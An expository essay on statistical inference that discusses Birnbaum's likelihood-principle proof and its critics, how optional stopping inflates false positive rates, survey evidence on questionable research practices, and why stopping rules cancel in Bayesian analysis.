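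He is less convincing when he adds that the proof involves no unperformed experiment because it starts from two that have both taken place. Mayo answers in her *Rejoinder* (2014) that the likelihood principle would then apply to a set of data only after someone had run the matching experiment. But the principle covers any pair of possible results, and its defenders use it to interpret single experiments.

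Peña and Berger explain most clearly where the two sides disagree. They separate the output of a method, such as the p-value a formula gives for an experiment, from the inference a person finally draws. Mayo's frequentist has a formula that gives 0.053 for the mixture whichever plan the flip chose. Because the output is the same for both results, her version of the sufficiency principle is satisfied. The frequentist then ignores that output and bases the final inference on the chosen plan, reporting 0.073 or 0.033, which satisfies conditionality too. This violates the likelihood principle without any contradiction.

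Birnbaum's sufficiency principle, however, applies to the final inference. It requires the same inference from both results of the mixture, but 0.073 and 0.033 differ. If we apply both principles to the output, conditionality fails, because the formula returns 0.053 for the mixture and a different value for each plan on its own. Mayo's counterexample works only if sufficiency applies to outputs and conditionality to inferences.

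This diagnosis seems correct, and it means that the proof is valid for the principles Birnbaum stated. In her *Rejoinder*, Mayo insists that her conditionality principle is Birnbaum's own, including its direction to ignore the structure of the mixture. She agrees that one can view "sufficiency and conditionality entail the likelihood principle" as a theorem, but denies that anyone can go on to assert the likelihood principle itself, because doing so requires both premises to be true at once.

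### Which premise to give up

A frequentist who conditions as Cox advised must therefore reject Birnbaum's sufficiency principle, at least for mixtures. They can still discard the order of the tosses within one plan, since it does not affect the error rates, but they will keep the name of the plan, because the error rates depend on it.

But the reasoning behind sufficiency also applies to the name of the plan. Someone who has only the merged report could pick a plan at random, choosing the twelve-toss plan with probability 4/5, and the invented label would have the same probabilities as the real one for every θ. The frequentist has to say that only the real label affects the strength of the evidence against a fair coin. Mayo would say that we learn from the real label which procedure produced the data, and so how easily it could have misled us. A likelihoodist will ask how a fact can matter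 to the evidence about θ if it is equally probable under every value of θ.

A strict follower of Neyman and Pearson can reject conditionality instead and average over both plans. Gandenberger illustrates the drawback with an example. You and a colleague, John, measure identical samples with equally accurate thermometers and get the same reading. John owns his thermometer, but you won yours in a coin toss that could have left you with a much worse one. John's result is barely significant, and he tells you that yours isn't, because you must allow for the toss. But if John won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago, by the same reasoning his result isn't significant either.

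That is a strange way to interpret a temperature reading, but it may be sensible for someone who repeats the same test many times, like the factory that tests tubes every day. Even Peña and Berger, who defend Birnbaum's proof, accept that interpretation for a company that regularly checks a production line.

A frequentist might also accept the theorem and its conclusion. The likelihood principle is a claim about when two results are equivalent as evidence. Gandenberger points out that it counts against p-values only if we add that a method should never give different outputs for equivalent evidence. Neyman would not have accepted this addition, since he justified methods by their long-run performance. In a post on Mayo's blog (Gandenberger and Hennig 2013, *U-PHIL*), Gandenberger suggests that frequentists answer Birnbaum in this way, without calling the proof unsound. Bjørnstad likewise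 says that the principle is not about evaluating methods and that their performance over repeated use still matters.

Mayo can't concede the question about evidence and defend error probabilities separately, because she holds that error probabilities are part of the evidence.

### Why Birnbaum changed his mind

Birnbaum later stopped supporting his own conclusion. Mayo traces his doubts to the published discussion of the 1962 paper, where Pratt criticised applying conditionality to mixtures that exist only in the mathematics. By 1968 Birnbaum considered the likelihood principle plausible only when the parameter has just two possible values, both specified in advance. In 1970 he wrote that he now rejected both the likelihood concept and the various proposals for expressing prior information formally. In a paper published posthumously in 1977, he denied that the likelihood principle was a principle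 of evidence.

Birnbaum had not found a mistake in the proof. According to Gandenberger, he went on refining it while favouring frequentist methods, and showed in 1972 that a weaker premise could replace sufficiency. He came to regret the other premise, conditionality, and wrote in 1975 that stating it as an unqualified equivalence had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

His reason was that interpretations based on likelihood alone "can be seriously misleading with high probability". As the trick deck showed, this can happen when the rival hypothesis is chosen to fit the data, but not when there are only two hypotheses, both chosen in advance.

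Birnbaum replaced the likelihood principle with what he called the confidence concept. A concept of statistical evidence is plausible, he wrote, only if it finds strong evidence for hypothesis A over hypothesis B with small probability when B is true, and with much larger probability when A is true. He used a test's two error rates to grade its results as strong, weak or worthless evidence. He took this standard from Neyman and Pearson but applied it to the question of evidence, which Neyman had declined to answer.

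Birnbaum called his confidence concept the "one rock in a shifting scene", but he never worked it out fully. It covers only two hypotheses, and it uses error rates fixed before the data, so it assigns the same strength of evidence to every rejection by the same test. Lindley's example with three outcomes showed that this can label a result as strong evidence when it is equally probable under both hypotheses. Mayo presents her account of severity as an extension of Birnbaum's concept that also uses the observed result. One case Birnbaum used to show that the likelihood principle conflicts with control of error was an experimenter who decides when to stop by looking at the data.

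## Optional stopping and the false positive rate

In optional stopping, a researcher decides when to stop collecting data by looking at the results as they come in. Typically the researcher tests the data, gets a p-value a little above 0.05, collects more data and tests again. Frequentists consider this the strongest case against the likelihood principle, because a researcher who continues long enough is certain to reject a true null hypothesis, yet the final likelihood function is the same as if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

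### More looks, more false positives

Suppose a researcher takes measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and tests at the 5 per cent level the hypothesis that the mean is zero. If the result isn't significant, the researcher doubles the sample and tests all the data together. When the mean is zero, each test alone has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting that hypothesis, and the chance that at least one does is 8.3 per cent. The total is less than 10 per cent because the second test includes the first test's data, so both would be significant in 1.7 per cent of experiments.

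Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the calculations for longer series of tests in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the rates for someone who tests normal data at equal intervals, each time at the 5 per cent level:

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
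| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Ten separate experiments would give at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. Ten looks at one growing data set do so only 19 per cent of the time, because a result far from significance at one look is usually still far from it at the next.

Survival data give similar figures. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials of two equally good treatments. Comparing survival up to five times in each trial produced a significant difference in about 14 per cent of them.

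The false positive rate rises more slowly with coin tosses, because only certain p-values are possible and a short run of tosses can't reach significance. For such data, Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces the 1969 paper's rates of 5.5 per cent for testing after each of 10 observations and 22.7 per cent for testing after each of 100.

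If an experimenter tests for a bias towards heads after every toss and stops as soon as the one-sided p-value is below 0.05, the probability of wrongly concluding that a fair coin is biased is 6.3 per cent within 12 tosses and 9.9 per cent within 20. If the third tail came on toss 12, as in the third-tail plan, the first 11 tosses contained nine heads. The p-value for nine heads in a planned 11 tosses is 0.033, so this experimenter would have stopped by toss 11 and reported a biased coin.

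### Why unlimited sampling always succeeds

The sample mean keeps crossing the threshold for significance even as it approaches the true mean of zero, because the threshold also approaches zero. This explains the bottom row of the table, which may seem surprising.

To see why, suppose the researcher looks after 1 observation, then after 100, then after 10,000, and so on. At each look, 99 per cent of the data are new, so each is almost an independent test with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of avoiding a false positive over m looks is roughly 0.95 to the power m, which shrinks towards zero and is already slightly below one half after 14 looks. By contrast, 1,000 equally spaced looks give a false positive rate of only 53 per cent, because most of them come late, when each new batch adds little to a large sample.

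The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact rate. Write Zₙ for the distance of the sample mean from zero after n observations, measured in standard errors, so that a two-sided test rejects at the 5 per cent level when Zₙ is above 1.96. If the true mean is zero, then with probability 1 the highest values of Zₙ keep pace with

√(2 ln ln n).

More precisely, Zₙ exceeds any fixed fraction of this quantity again and again, however long sampling goes on. The quantity has no upper limit, so Zₙ is certain to pass 1.96 eventually, and also 3 or 10. But the quantity grows extremely slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 920 observations and 3 at about 10³⁹. Zₙ can pass these values much sooner by chance, but this is not guaranteed.

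Although stopping is certain, the average number of observations needed is infinite. Wald proved that if the observations have mean zero and variance σ², and the average number taken before stopping is a finite number N, then the average squared total at stopping is σ²N. But this sampler stops only when the squared total is at least 1.96², or 3.84, times σ² times the number of observations, so the average squared total would have to be at least 3.84σ²N. This contradicts Wald's result, so N can't be finite.

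A website that compares two versions of a page on its visitors can easily collect thousands of observations and check them continuously. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated this kind of monitoring, including a more cautious user who stops only when the p-value is below 0.05 and a standard calculation also shows that the sample is large enough for the effect observed so far. Even this user had a false positive rate of more than 10 per cent after 10,000 observations.

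### Stopping at the 169th observation

Mayo turns this into an argument about evidence. One researcher plans to take 169 observations with a known standard deviation σ. Another keeps sampling until the mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at observation 169. Both get a sample mean of 0.15σ. The first researcher reports a p-value of 0.05. The second would also report 0.05 by treating the sample size as fixed, but anyone who follows the second researcher's rule is certain to get such a result eventually.

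The two likelihood functions are proportional. The second researcher's decision to continue depends only on the observations so far, so the stopping rule adds no factor to the likelihood that depends on the true mean. By the likelihood principle, the two results are therefore the same evidence about the mean.

In the comments under Mayo's blog post *ReBlogging the Likelihood Principle #2*, a reader objected to this step, arguing that the sampler tends to stop sooner if the true mean is far from zero, so the number of observations is evidence about the mean. Another reader agreed, but replied that the joint probability of the observations and their number is still proportional to the probability of the observations alone. The number therefore adds no information about the mean for someone who already has the observations.

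David Cox and David Hinkley discussed the case in their 1974 textbook. They held that it conflicts with what they called the weak repeated sampling principle, which rules out procedures that would mislead us most of the time for some possible value of the parameter, here zero. The ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval at observation 169 runs from 0 to 0.30σ. Whenever this sampler stops, zero lies at the edge of the interval or outside it, so if the true mean is zero, the interval never properly contains it. Mayo quotes Cox's 1978 conclusion that the example "is enough to refute the strong likelihood principle".

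A frequentist can still get a sensible p-value from the second experiment. If we count an earlier stop as more extreme, the p-value is the chance that this sampler would have stopped by observation 169 if the mean were zero. That is about 0.41, by interpolation between the figures for 100 and 1,000 looks. If the sampler had stopped after two observations, the p-value would have been 0.083. Some results of the procedure can therefore be informative even though it is certain to reject eventually, but a late rejection should impress us much less than an early one. A researcher who reports 0.05 for both conceals this difference.

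It is less clear whether the example refutes the likelihood principle. The principle implies that the two results are equally strong evidence, but not that either is strong evidence against zero. Berger and Wolpert blame the p-value, because anyone who keeps sampling long enough can make it as small as they like.

The likelihood ratios partly support them. At observation 169, the data favour a mean of 0.15σ over a mean of zero by a factor of 6.8, which Royall would not have called even fairly strong evidence. The factor is about 6.8 whenever the sampler stops, because the rival value is chosen to match the sample mean, as the trick deck was chosen to match the card. The sampler has no such guarantee against a rival named in advance. For example, the same data favour zero over a mean of 0.5σ by a factor of more than 4,000. The 1/k limit on misleading ratios holds for such a rival even with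 unlimited sampling, so if the mean is zero, the chance of ever reaching 6.8 is at most about 15 per cent.

Cox's argument therefore works against anyone who ignores the stopping rule but treats a mean 1.96 standard errors from zero as strong evidence in itself. It is weaker against a likelihoodist, who insists on comparing two stated hypotheses. A Bayesian replies differently, by averaging over the rival values with a prior. But someone who only wants to know whether the data are consistent with a mean of zero, with no rival in mind, can't use either reply.

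### What researchers do

Psychologists took up the issue after 2010, when several well-known findings failed to replicate. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a mild form of optional stopping (described in Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023, *Big little lies*). Their simulated researcher started with 20 participants in each group and added 10 more if the result wasn't significant, which raised the false positive rate from 5 to 7.7 per cent. When the researcher could also choose between outcome measures, adjust for gender and drop an experimental condition, the rate rose to 61 per cent.

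Stefan and Schönbrodt ran simulations with different starting sizes, maximum sizes and batch sizes. A larger minimum sample reduced the inflation, but checking after every participant still clearly raised the false positive rate, so a journal can't prevent the inflation just by requiring a minimum sample size.

The false positive rate rises the longer researchers keep testing. Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, describe a researcher who tests 10 observations, gets a p-value of 0.10, and then tests again after each new observation until she reaches significance at 20. In 10,000 simulations of this procedure with no real effect and a limit of 1,000 observations, 46 per cent reached significance, with a median sample of 56. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with 100 looks and found false positives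 in 37.6 per cent, almost exactly the figure from 1969.

The best-known evidence on how many researchers practise optional stopping comes from *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012), a survey sent to 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, of whom 2,155 responded. One group learned that the survey team would give more to charity the more truthful their answers were, as judged by a scoring formula. In this group, 58 per cent admitted to having decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance, compared with 56 per cent of the others. The gap was larger for stopping early because the desired result had appeared, which 23 per cent admitted with the incentive and 16 per cent without it. Most of those who admitted to either practice thought it defensible.

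Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, criticised the survey on two grounds. Its question about letting earlier results influence whether to collect more data didn't distinguish between extending a study and starting a new one, so they thought no honest researcher could answer no. They also objected that the share of researchers who have ever used a practice is a poor guide to how often they use it. If 60 per cent of researchers have used a practice, each in a tenth of their studies, it affects only 6 per cent of studies.

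Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 German psychologists with reworded questions and asked how many published findings each practice had affected. Their prevalence estimates for the ten practices were orders of magnitude lower than the American survey's. Judging how far to trust one paper requires this kind of figure, while the American survey is better evidence that many psychologists didn't regard optional stopping as a mistake. A 2021 meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues, quoted in the course notes *Prevalence of QRPs*, found that 12.5 per cent of researchers had engaged in at least one questionable practice, but this figure doesn't separate optional stopping from the rest.

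Peeking at data also does less harm than the false positive rate suggests, because the extra data help to detect real effects, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out. Consider the researcher who tests once, doubles the sample if the result is not significant and tests again. If the real effect is just large enough for the first test to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, the second test raises the power to 81 per cent. The ratio of power to false positive rate falls only from 10 to 9.8. If true and false null hypotheses are equally common, about 9 per cent of the significant results will be false with or without the second test.

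But a researcher who collects the full sample before testing once has 79 per cent power and a 5 per cent false positive rate, a ratio of almost 16. Peeking saves some participants compared with that plan but produces more false positives. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, see nothing inherently wrong with extending a study, which can be sensible when several projects compete for a limited pool of participants. They object to ignoring the stopping rule in the analysis.

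### The argument from intentions

Critics of frequentist methods reply that if stopping rules matter, evidence depends on what an experimenter privately intended. Suppose two co-authors toss a coin together. Ann means to toss it 12 times and Ben means to continue until the third tail, but they never discuss it. The third tail comes on toss 12, so both are happy to stop. The p-value is 0.073 under Ann's plan and 0.033 under Ben's. To choose between these p-values, a reader would have to know which co-author would have given way if the third tail had come on toss 9 or toss 15, a disagreement they never had.

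The usual reply is that a stopping rule is a property of the procedure, like the number of participants or the accuracy of an instrument. Patra and Jha, for instance, list monitoring (when researchers examine the data and what makes them stop) as part of a study's design. In Colling and Szűcs's simulation, a computer program with no intentions drew the numbers and applied the rule, and the false positive rate was still 46 per cent. So when a result comes from optional stopping, a frequentist cares about how easily the procedure produces small p-values when the null hypothesis is true, not about the researcher's honesty.

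A researcher's motive for adding data makes no difference to the false positive rate. Ludbrook distinguishes a good reason, that the first estimate of the sample size was uncertain, from a bad one, that the researcher is chasing a p-value of 0.05. He also reports an argument that someone who re-estimates the sample size after a near miss needn't adjust the final p-value. But if researchers with either motive double the sample after any non-significant result and test again at the 5 per cent level, their false positive rate is 8.3 per cent. Extending the study only after a near miss still pushes the rate above 5 per cent, as in the trial whose manager would have paid for extra patients. Fiedler and Schwarz's rewording, which asks about collecting more data *in order to* make a result significant, matters for judging researchers but not for calculating error rates.

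This answers the charge that frequentists make evidence depend on states of mind, but it doesn't explain why the stopping rule should matter to the evidence once we have the data. Even if Ann and Ben had written their plans into two programs, the engineer's question about the broken voltmeter would still apply to their stopping rules. The argument from intentions adds little to that question except where no definite procedure exists.

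Such cases are common. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* points out that reviewers often ask authors to add participants when a p-value is 0.07, but almost never when it is 0.03. A researcher who planned a fixed sample and got 0.03 might therefore have used a larger one if the result had been weaker, because reviewers whom the journal had not yet chosen could have asked for it. Pocock asked organisers of cancer trials about their stopping rules, and 22 of the 38 trials for which he received answers had none.

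A frequentist can reduce the problem by counting earlier stops as more extreme, as in the case of the 169 observations. The p-value then depends only on the looks up to the stopping point, not on what would have happened later. With this ordering, the author who tested once and got 0.03 can report 0.03, whatever the reviewers might have asked for, but Alice must allow for the earlier looks at which she would have stopped. The ordering doesn't restore the 5 per cent error rate for the whole process, which includes the extended studies. It also doesn't help Ann and Ben, who never agreed on what would make them stop.

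For Ann and Ben, a frequentist could report both p-values, or decline to give one, saying that their experiment was badly designed. Declining is reasonable if the stopping rule is like an instrument's accuracy, since a measurement is hard to interpret when the accuracy is unknown. Critics would reply that unknown accuracy leaves the likelihood function unknown, whereas here it is known exactly. They also worry that a researcher could choose, after the fact, whichever rule gives the better result. *fbst*, an article on a Bayesian software package, calls the stopping rule an extra "researcher degree of freedom" for this reason. Publishing the plan in advance removes that freedom, but only for studies that had a plan.

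Strict error control is also awkward because it can stop a researcher from rejecting the null hypothesis, however much new evidence arrives. Suppose a researcher plans 100 observations, tests at exactly the 5 per cent level and gets a p-value of 0.06. The planned test already has a false positive rate of 5 per cent, so any chance of rejecting after further data would push the total rate above 5 per cent. A colleague who planned the larger sample from the start could reject on the same observations.

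The increase in the false positive rate can be small. If the researcher uses a 0.1 per cent level for the second test, the total rate is at most 5.1 per cent, and the report can state that figure. Clinical trialists avoid the problem by setting stricter thresholds before they first look at the data. But someone who treats 5 per cent as an absolute limit has to tell the researcher that it is too late to test the new data, because the first test already used the full 5 per cent.

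Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage rejected this view in a 1963 article for psychologists. In a passage Mayo quotes under her blog post, they wrote that researchers may properly collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven", and that the stopping rule is irrelevant to interpreting the results. This advice is safe only if a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule has some protection against the sampler who was certain to reject the null hypothesis.

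## Why the stopping rule cancels in Bayesian inference

Edwards, Lindman and Savage based their advice on the stopping rule principle, which holds that a stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence in the data if it depends only on the data observed. Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) quotes their general statement, which covers even a rule that is sure to end the experiment eventually. If such a rule stops the experiment after n observations, those observations mean the same as if the researcher had planned to take exactly n.

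Savage rejected this idea when he first heard it from Barnard in the summer of 1952, and thought it a scandal that a professional could advance something "so patently wrong". In July 1959, at a meeting of statisticians in London to discuss his views, he said he could scarcely believe that some people resisted an idea "so patently right". *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), the record of that meeting, shows Barnard moving away from the idea.

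*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) credits Barnard as probably the first to formulate the principle, in 1947. He had defended it with the argument from intentions, but by 1959 he limited it to choices between fully specified hypotheses. He now thought the stopping rule did matter when a researcher has only one hypothesis and wants to know whether the data agree with it. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception until the score is significant at one in ten thousand. He would judge that result by how long it took to reach, much as a frequentist can give the sampler who stops at the 169th observation a p-value of 0.41.

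Savage answered that the alternatives in this example are specified well enough. If the score differs from chance, it is presumably higher, and general experience suggests that any such difference is very small. Savage had never been comfortable with Barnard's argument from intentions and relied on Bayes's theorem instead. Mayo writes in Error Statistics' *George Barnard’s birthday* (2017) that when she met Barnard in the 1980s, he was closer to the frequentists than to the likelihood school.

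### The factor that cancels

Suppose that after each observation the experimenter stops with some probability, which may depend on all the observations so far but on nothing else. If the parameter is θ, the probability of observing x₁, …, xₙ in that order and then stopping is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) × S(x₁, …, xₙ).

Here S is the chance of going on after each of the first n − 1 observations, multiplied by the chance of stopping after the last one. It can be complicated, but it depends only on the observations, so it is the same number for every θ. Bayes's theorem then gives

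posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) × S ÷ the sum of the same product over all values of θ.

S multiplies the top line and every term in the sum, so it cancels.

Under both plans for the coin, S is 1, because the plan and the 12 tosses together determine that the experimenter stopped there. If the experimenter instead rolled a die after each toss and stopped on a six, S would be (5/6)¹¹ × 1/6, or 0.022. The record would be much less probable, but by the same factor whether the coin is fair or biased.

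With a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is at most 1/2 is therefore 0.046 for all three experimenters. This equals the chance of ten or more heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin, 378/8192. Ann and Ben never agreed on when to stop, but they can report the same figure without settling that disagreement.

The argument holds only if the parameter affects the decision to stop solely through the recorded data and the prior does not depend on the stopping rule. Some default priors do depend on it.

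Savage's lecture, which opens the volume by Savage and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to a harder problem. Children with a serious disease come to a clinic at various times after its onset. Doctors observe them until they die, survive five years from onset, or are withdrawn by their parents. To estimate the chance of surviving five years, Savage divides the period into short intervals. If x children are under observation when an interval begins and y of them survive it, the interval contributes pʸ(1 − p)ˣ⁻ʸ to the likelihood, where p is the chance of surviving that interval. The process that determined how many children were present contributes a factor that does not involve p and therefore cancels. Savage warned that in practice children may come and go for reasons connected with their prognosis, in which case the factor may involve p and need not cancel.

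Mayo thinks that supporters of preregistration, the publication of a study's plan in advance, should not accept this cancellation. A reader who loses confidence in a result after learning that the researcher would have kept sampling until it was significant is treating the stopping rule as relevant to the evidence. A Bayesian can still value preregistration because a published plan makes it harder to leave out data or to choose a prior after seeing the results, either of which would change the posterior. But a Bayesian who has all the data and a prior fixed in advance must consider the reader's loss of confidence a mistake.

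### The 169th observation again

Armitage raised this problem at the 1959 meeting. According to *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on a stopping rule, but counted this against them. He said that if someone had deliberately stopped when the data were far enough from the hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

The case of the 169 observations allows us to check this. To test whether the mean is exactly zero, a Bayesian gives that value some prior probability and spreads the rest over other values. Suppose the observations have variance 1, and that under the alternative the mean comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayes factor is the ratio by which the data change the odds between the two hypotheses, with the parameter averaged over its prior. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*,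 gives a formula for this case. If z is the distance of the sample mean from zero in standard errors, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is

exp(½z² × n/(n + 1)) ÷ √(n + 1).

With n = 169 and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis of a zero mean is 6.75 ÷ 13.04, or 0.52, so the data favour the null by a factor of about 1.9. Someone who began with even odds would give the null a probability of 0.66. The sampler was certain to reach a significant result, but this one is slight evidence for the null hypothesis.

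The 6.75 is almost the same as 6.8, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean, 0.15. We divide by 13 because the alternative spreads its probability mostly over means between −2 and 2 rather than concentrating it on 0.15, and most of those means make a sample mean of 0.15 very improbable.

The Bayes factor is also 1.9 for the researcher who planned 169 observations from the start. The Bayesian therefore agrees with Mayo that the second researcher has no good evidence against zero, but thinks the first has none either. On this view, the p-value of 0.05 overstates the evidence in both cases.

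The figure depends on the prior. If the alternative has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the same data favour it by a factor of 1.9. But no normal distribution centred on zero can raise the factor above 2.1, so the evidence against zero is weak under any such alternative.

### Lindley's paradox

The gap between p-values and Bayes factors widens as the sample grows. Under the alternative with variance 1, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero favours the null hypothesis by a factor of 15 with 10,000 observations and 146 with a million. With fewer than about 42 observations, it favours the alternative. Jeffreys discussed this disagreement in 1939, and it became known as Lindley's paradox after Lindley wrote about it in 1957.

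In one city, for example, 49,581 of 98,451 newborn babies were boys. The two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that boys and girls are equally likely is 0.023. But the data are 19 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative that every proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is because the observed proportion, 0.5036, is much closer to 1/2 than to most of the values the alternative allows.

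This is a poor reason to believe that boys and girls are equally common, because the alternative hypothesis gives a proportion of 0.9 the same prior weight as one of 0.51. A Bayesian who spreads all the prior probability evenly over all proportions, with none reserved for exactly 1/2, gets a probability of about 0.99 that boys are more common.

Cox made a similar objection at the London meeting. After very many observations with a sample mean near zero, the true mean must be either exactly zero or in a narrow band close to zero. The prior gives that band a very small probability, so Cox thought the choice of prior partly decided the issue in advance. He said the Bayesian was answering a different question from whether the data are consistent with zero. I. J. Good, a Bayesian, suggested using a prior whose density rises to infinity near zero, at least for very large experiments.

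Savage granted that the priors under discussion didn't suit many practical problems. But he argued that a p-value conflicts with the likelihood principle, and so with every possible prior. The failure of one kind of prior was therefore no reason to adopt a method that no prior could justify. This is a good argument against using p-values as probabilities, but the researcher still has to find a prior for the narrow band. Until someone does, a factor of 146 in favour of the null hypothesis depends as much on the prior as on the data.

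### A limit on misleading evidence

Armitage also asked whether a determined sampler could drive the posterior probability of a true hypothesis as low as desired. Savage thought this as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine. His example was an urn containing either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. A sampler draws balls with replacement, hoping to show that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis by 3, and each black ball divides it by 3. To get a ratio above 10, the sampler has to draw three more red balls than black, which gives a ratio of 27.

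Suppose the urn is mostly black, and let a be the chance of ever being one red ball ahead. The first ball is red with probability 1/4. Otherwise the sampler is one behind and must gain a net two red balls, which has probability a². So a = 1/4 + (3/4)a², which has the solutions 1/3 and 1. Since black balls are more common, the right solution is 1/3, and the chance of ever being three ahead is (1/3)³, or 1/27. The sampler therefore has a 26/27 chance of never reaching the goal.

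The general limit takes only a few more lines. Write p₀ for the probability of a sequence of observations under the null hypothesis, which must specify that probability exactly. Write p₁ for its probability under the alternative, averaged over the prior if the alternative covers many values. Now list every sequence at which the ratio p₁/p₀ reaches k for the first time. Each of them has p₀ ≤ p₁/k, and no experiment can produce two of them, so we can add up their probabilities:

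P₀(the ratio ever reaches k) ≤ P₁(the ratio ever reaches k)/k ≤ 1/k.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if sampling never ends. Stopping earlier cannot raise this chance. The same limit holds for other statistics that behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

Edwards, Lindman and Savage pointed out in 1963 that someone who tries to collect data until a true hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.01 will usually fail. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2, its odds must fall to 1 to 99, so the Bayes factor against it must reach 99, and the chance of this is at most 1/99. With a prior of 0.9, the factor must reach 891. The limit is weaker if the researcher already doubted the hypothesis. With a prior of 0.1, a factor of 11 is enough, and the chance of reaching it could be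 as high as 9 per cent.

The limit doesn't conflict with the law of the iterated logarithm, because a Bayes factor of 20 requires a larger z as the sample grows. For the normal alternative with variance 1, the figures are:

| Observations | Distance from zero needed for a Bayes factor of 20, in standard errors | √(2 ln ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 3.35 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 3.90 | 2.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 2.29 |

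The last column gives the distance that the sample mean is certain to keep coming close to if the true mean is zero. The distance required for the Bayes factor grows faster, so in most cases the sampler never reaches it.

Armitage was right about one kind of prior, however. Suppose the prior for the mean is normal with variance 1, with no extra probability at exactly zero. At the 169th observation, the posterior probability that the mean is zero or less is only 0.025. The sampler was bound to reach a result of about this strength in one direction or the other, even if the true mean was exactly zero. Savage conceded a similar point, that if the mean is very slightly negative, a determined sampler is almost sure to convince you that it is positive.

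He answered that you had been very sure beforehand that the mean was not so close to zero. Averaged over the negative values your prior allows, the chance of multiplying the odds of a positive mean by ten is still at most one in ten. This answer is consistent, but it reassures only people who believe their priors. A researcher who adopts a smooth prior for convenience, but suspects the effect may be exactly zero, can be misled in the way Armitage feared.

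### Simulated error rates

The psychologist John Kruschke simulated these methods with coin tosses in *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013), a post on his blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis. In one, a researcher calculates a Bayes factor after every toss, comparing the hypothesis that the coin is fair with the alternative that every value of θ is equally likely. The researcher accepts that the coin is fair when the data favour that hypothesis by more than 3, rejects it when they favour the alternative by more than 3, and otherwise keeps tossing.

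*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) reports results for the textbook version from 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 tosses. When the coin was fair, the share of sequences in which the rule wrongly rejected fairness levelled off at just over 20 per cent. Kazin also ran repeated significance tests on 200 fair coins for up to 30,000 tosses each, and the share of rejections was still growing towards 100 per cent.

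A rate of 20 per cent is below the limit of one third for a threshold of 3, partly because many sequences end when the researcher accepts the fair coin, after which the evidence can't turn against it.

Most of the errors come very early. Four heads in a row have probability 1/16 if the coin is fair and 1/5 under the flat alternative, which gives a Bayes factor of 3.2. The rule therefore rejects any coin that begins with four heads or four tails, as one fair coin in eight does, although the two-sided p-value for such a start is 0.125, which is not significant. With a threshold of 20, the earliest possible rejection would take eight heads or eight tails in a row, which happens with one fair coin in 128, and the error rate could never exceed 5 per cent.

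The rule also sometimes accepts a biased coin as fair. It did so in almost 40 per cent of sequences when the probability of heads was 65 per cent. The 1/k limit applies only to false rejections. The flat alternative makes false acceptances more likely because it gives much of its probability to extreme biases and so predicts the results of a moderately biased coin poorly.

Kruschke was mainly concerned with estimates. A researcher who stops when the result looks extreme tends to exaggerate the size of the effect, whether the method is Bayesian or not. He therefore recommended stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it supports the null hypothesis. In Kazin's simulations, this left 62 per cent of fair coins undecided, because the interval of plausible values overlapped the edge of the range that counted as practically fair, 0.45 to 0.55. Stopping as soon as the interval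 lay wholly inside or outside that range wrongly rejected about 6 per cent of fair coins.

### Three meanings of "Bayesians can stop when they like"

Hendriksen and colleagues distinguish three different claims that people may be making when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping.

The stopping rule cancels, so it leaves the posterior odds unchanged. Someone who knows the data but not the rule can calculate the same posterior as someone who knows both. The cancellation does not establish how often the posterior will mislead.

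Rouder asked whether posterior odds remain calibrated when the researcher checks the data before deciding whether to collect more. If they do, then among many reports of 3.5 to 1 odds in favour of the null hypothesis, the null should be true 3.5 times as often as the alternative.

Rouder tested this by simulation. The effect was zero under the null hypothesis and 0.4 standard deviations under the alternative. He ran 20,000 experiments under each, with ten observations per experiment and even prior odds. Among the experiments whose posterior odds were close to 3.5 to 1 in favour of the null, 3,072 came from the null and 858 from the alternative, a ratio of 3.6.

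Next, the simulated researcher kept sampling until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until there were 25 observations. About 58 per cent of experiments reached 10 to 1, and the distribution of the odds looked very different, with clumps near the stopping points. But at each value of the odds, the proportion of experiments from each hypothesis still matched those odds. This was also true when the researcher stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, although this rule gave the significance test a false positive rate of 11.5 per cent.

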